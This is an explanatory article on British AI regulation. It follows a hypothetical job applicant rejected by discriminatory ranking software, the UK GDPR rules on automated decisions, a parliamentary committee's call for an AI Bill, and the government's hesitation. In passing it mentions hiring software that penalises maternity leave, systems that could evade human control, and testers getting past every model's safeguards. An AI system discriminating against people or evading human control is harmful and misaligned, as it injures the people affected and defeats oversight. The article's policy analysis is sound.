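In Britain, existing regulators apply their own laws on equality, personal data or online safety to the organisations that use AI. The country has no general AI statute, and outside fields such as medical devices and driverless cars, no regulator can stop a company from releasing an AI system. It also has neither China's registration of chatbots nor an American-style review of new models. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, none of them dedicated to it. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a single AI regulator.

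### One rejected applicant

Suppose a British logistics firm uses an American company's program to rank 600 job applicants, and its recruiter opens only the top 20 files. The program has learned to mark applicants down for gaps in employment, and it rejects a woman who spent a year on maternity leave. Several bodies have some connection with her case.

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
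|---|---|---|
| Employment tribunal | Order the firm to compensate her for discrimination | Act unless she sues, or take the program off the market |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Investigate, support her case, ask a court for an injunction | Impose fines |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Demand information, order the firm to stop using applicants' data, fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Award her compensation, or veto a product before launch |
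| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Nothing, because recruitment software is outside its sectors | |
| AI Security Institute, a government research body | Test models that developers choose to share | Give orders to anyone |

She would first have to suspect that the employment gap was the reason. She would then have to show the tribunal that the program puts women at a disadvantage, which requires data on other applicants that only the firm or the program's maker has. In February, the EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described a real case of this kind to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). An Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising Black faces, did not recognise him. He did not know whom to ask for help, and he could not have afforded to sue without the EHRC's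 support.

Even if the woman wins, her judgment is against one employer. If 200 employers use the same program, the judgment does not oblige the other 199 to stop using it. The ICO can investigate the program's maker only where the maker handles personal data, and equality law mainly binds the employer, which did not design the ranking.

Police forces are also responsible for software they did not write. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the legal framework was insufficient, the force's data protection assessment was deficient and the force had not met its equality duty. Stephenson told the committee that live facial recognition was first used in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it.

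### Automated decisions since February 2026

The woman's strongest rights may come from Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's data protection regulation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced these articles, which replaced the original Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the old article, the firm needed a contract, a law or her explicit consent to justify a fully automated rejection. It can now rely on almost any lawful ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, so it no longer has to argue that automatic shortlisting is necessary.

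Article 22B keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is fully automated. The firm must give the woman information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the change in his evidence to the committee, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He argued that Parliament should not prescribe where organisations may automate, and that the most important protections remained. The remaining rights take effect only after the decision. Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the committee that the Act and the government's optimism about AI had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making".

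All four safeguards depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Under Article 22A, a decision is fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The article does not specify how much time, evidence or authority the person needs. Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

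The test gives the firm an incentive to have the recruiter glance at every rejection rather than carefully review the contested ones. If a tenth of the 580 rejected applicants contest the result and she spends ten minutes on each of their files, the work takes almost ten hours. If she instead glances at all 580 rejections for 30 seconds each, she finishes in under five hours, and the firm can argue that it doesn't owe anyone the safeguards. A glance should fail the test, because it gives her no real chance to disagree with the ranking. But applicants cannot see how long she spent, so someone with access to the firm's records has to check. The ICO must write a code of practice on automated decisions, which could set out what to look for in such a check. In February it was still waiting for the regulations it needed to begin.

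### What the official knew about the system

The Article 22C safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. But public authorities also have a common-law duty to inform themselves before they decide. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty covers the software an official relies on.

The duty comes from a dispute about schools. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for these schools in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary lost because he had not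 found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation needs to know whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions show how this argument could apply, although the travel match HMRC used was not AI. HMRC moved the payroll check after its pilot, so a claimant could argue that HMRC could no longer tell from the pilot how often the match was wrong.

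Anyone who challenges a decision because the authority inquired too little faces a high threshold. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this test is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the more its reliability matters.

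Courts may already expect decision-makers to make fuller inquiries when liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) reports an immigration detention case that suggests a more demanding duty of inquiry than lawyers had assumed. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where its key data came from.

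The duty does not help the rejected job applicant, because it binds public authorities and not private employers. Enforcing it also requires a lawsuit. Daly points out in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that a court reviews the information that was before the decision-maker, which rarely covers how software influences staff. In Canada's visa system, for example, software approves the simple applications and officers see only the harder ones. This may make officers more suspicious, but the case files would not show it.

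English courts can see somewhat more, because an authority must disclose relevant material when someone challenges its decision. It cannot disclose an error rate it never measured, but under Huq's reading of *Tameside*, failing to obtain that measurement could itself make the decision unlawful.

### The Joint Committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights consists of six MPs and six members of the House of Lords. After ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, it published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks.

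The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), sets out four problems that bear on the rejected applicant's case:

- Regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks.
- The mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement, and the law should make this clearer.
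- People often lack the information and the procedures they need to challenge a decision.
- The law consists of separate rules for particular harms and sectors, with gaps between them.

The evidence for the first finding is strong. In February Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, asked the regulators whether any of them could approve or reject a new AI product. The EHRC and the ICO said they could not. When she asked the minister which regulators could block a system, he named the new rules on automated decisions. Those rules set conditions for the organisation that uses a system but do not require anyone to inspect the system before use.

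The committee wants an AI Bill with duties that increase with risk. Rijo (2026) summarises its 20 recommendations in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*. Software for planning social events would face light rules, while systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Developers, suppliers and users would each have to take precautions suited to their role. The Bill would ban some uses, such as inferring people's emotions, as well as very powerful systems that risk causing widespread harm, including by evading human control. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice, receive complaints and punish breaches, and could take systems off the market.

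Prior approval would be a form of licensing, much stricter than self-assessment under the EU's AI Act. The burden would depend on which systems Parliament classed as high-risk. If every hiring program counted, the regulator would need enough staff to examine each one and its major updates, or employers would wait months for improvements.

### The government's position

Narayan told the committee in February that most regulators check compliance after release, as they do with other technologies. He thought this was an appropriate starting point when combined with the AI Security Institute's voluntary testing of advanced models before release. He had not seen a single analysis of gaps in AI regulation across the economy. Ministers had found a gap in online safety law's coverage of chatbots and had sought powers to close it.

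The government's reply to the report was due by 14 November, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed with no commitments. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) added to the pressure by listing ten gaps in the control of advanced AI, including the lack of powers to access models, require incident reports and halt deployment.

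Ministers have since discussed the subject but have not accepted the proposals. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common safeguards through its presidency of the G20 in 2027 before it introduces a dedicated AI law. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a further reason for waiting when he told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

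Reynolds's argument has some force against licensing general-purpose models, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and could launch elsewhere first if British approval were slow. The argument is much weaker against regulating particular uses. A maker of recruitment software that wants British customers can test its product for that market, as car and medical device makers do.

The government is also seeking some new powers over developers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause that ministers added to a cyber security bill in October. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

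### One regulator or thirteen

Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which do great good and great damage and which no developed country would leave without a specialist regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that AI may be more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments mostly regulate through the sectors that use it.

One argument for pooling expertise is that some regulators have much more of it than others. Ofcom employs around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but it estimates that it regulates about 150,000 online services, or 2,500 for each specialist. The EHRC's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson describes as a 35% cut. On her figure, the EHRC would now need about £26 million to match what its budget could buy in 2012. A single AI regulator could examine the hiring program once on behalf of every employer that uses it. But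 if it recruited Ofcom's specialists, Ofcom would be less able to regulate online services.

Stephenson thinks the government should first fund the existing regulators properly. Restoring the EHRC's budget would cost about £9 million a year and would not require a new law, so it could help sooner than a new body. But it would not give anyone the power to test or refuse a product.

Regulators can also share knowledge. Four of them, including the ICO and Ofcom, belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Breeze thinks four is about the right number because coordination gets harder as more join. Four members have six relationships to maintain, while 13 would have 78.

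Sector regulators' main advantage is that they know their field. The EHRC understands when penalising a career break amounts to sex discrimination, while a new AI regulator would have to learn this or ask the EHRC. The advantage disappears where no sector regulator exists. Stephenson considers healthcare well regulated but social security much less so, citing HMRC's Child Benefit checks.

An AI regulator would also need a definition of AI. Narayan pointed out that existing duties apply equally to AI and to simpler statistics. When the committee asked him about a benefit fraud algorithm that had produced discriminatory results, he could not remember whether it was an AI model or a linear regression, a basic statistical method. Equality law applies in either case, but under an AI Act the distinction might determine whether the regulator could intervene at all. Robodebt, which used simple averaging,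 would raise the same problem.

A compromise would keep the sector regulators and add a central body. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a statutory body with strong authority that would bring the existing regulators together. In the hiring case, this body could test the program and order its maker to fix it, while the EHRC and the tribunal dealt with the employer. This arrangement would make better use of existing knowledge than a single regulator, provided that the law states who acts first. Without that rule, the central body could become another office that refers the woman elsewhere.

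### Independence, access and the power to stop

The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces equality law against government departments, but the government sets the commission's budget. If ministers funded a new AI regulator, it would also depend on the government it oversees, and those ministers want AI to drive economic growth. Fees from AI companies would reduce that dependence but could make the regulator reliant on a few large developers. Parliament could instead approve the budget directly, as it does for the National Audit Office.

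Access to models is a harder problem because the AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that a Commons committee was concerned about reports that some developers had not given the institute their models to test. Narayan now describes its access as unparalleled and sees no reason to change its status. He may be right that companies share more with researchers than they would with an enforcer. But in the same hearing an MP, Chi Onwurah, cited the institute's December 2025 report, in which testers had overcome the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute could tell the developers, but it could not delay a release. Parliament could leave the testing to the institute and give another body the power to demand access and act on the results.

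Existing powers to stop a system depend on the kind of harm. The ICO can order an organisation to stop processing data. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to a service, though it had not used this power by February. The EHRC also has to go to court. None of them has a general power to withdraw a discriminatory program from every employer that uses it, and this is the best argument for a central body. Withdrawing a program could disrupt hundreds of businesses at once, so its maker would need a quick way to appeal.

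Sir Desmond Swayne, a committee member, asked the minister, Narayan, what would happen if a regulator found that software a public service depended on was unlawful. Narayan assumed that the authority would move to another system while enforcement continued. He agreed that back-up systems were important but did not point to any rule that requires one. Canada's directive on automated decisions already requires contingency planning. Without a similar duty in Britain, a regulator might hesitate to switch off a faulty benefits system.
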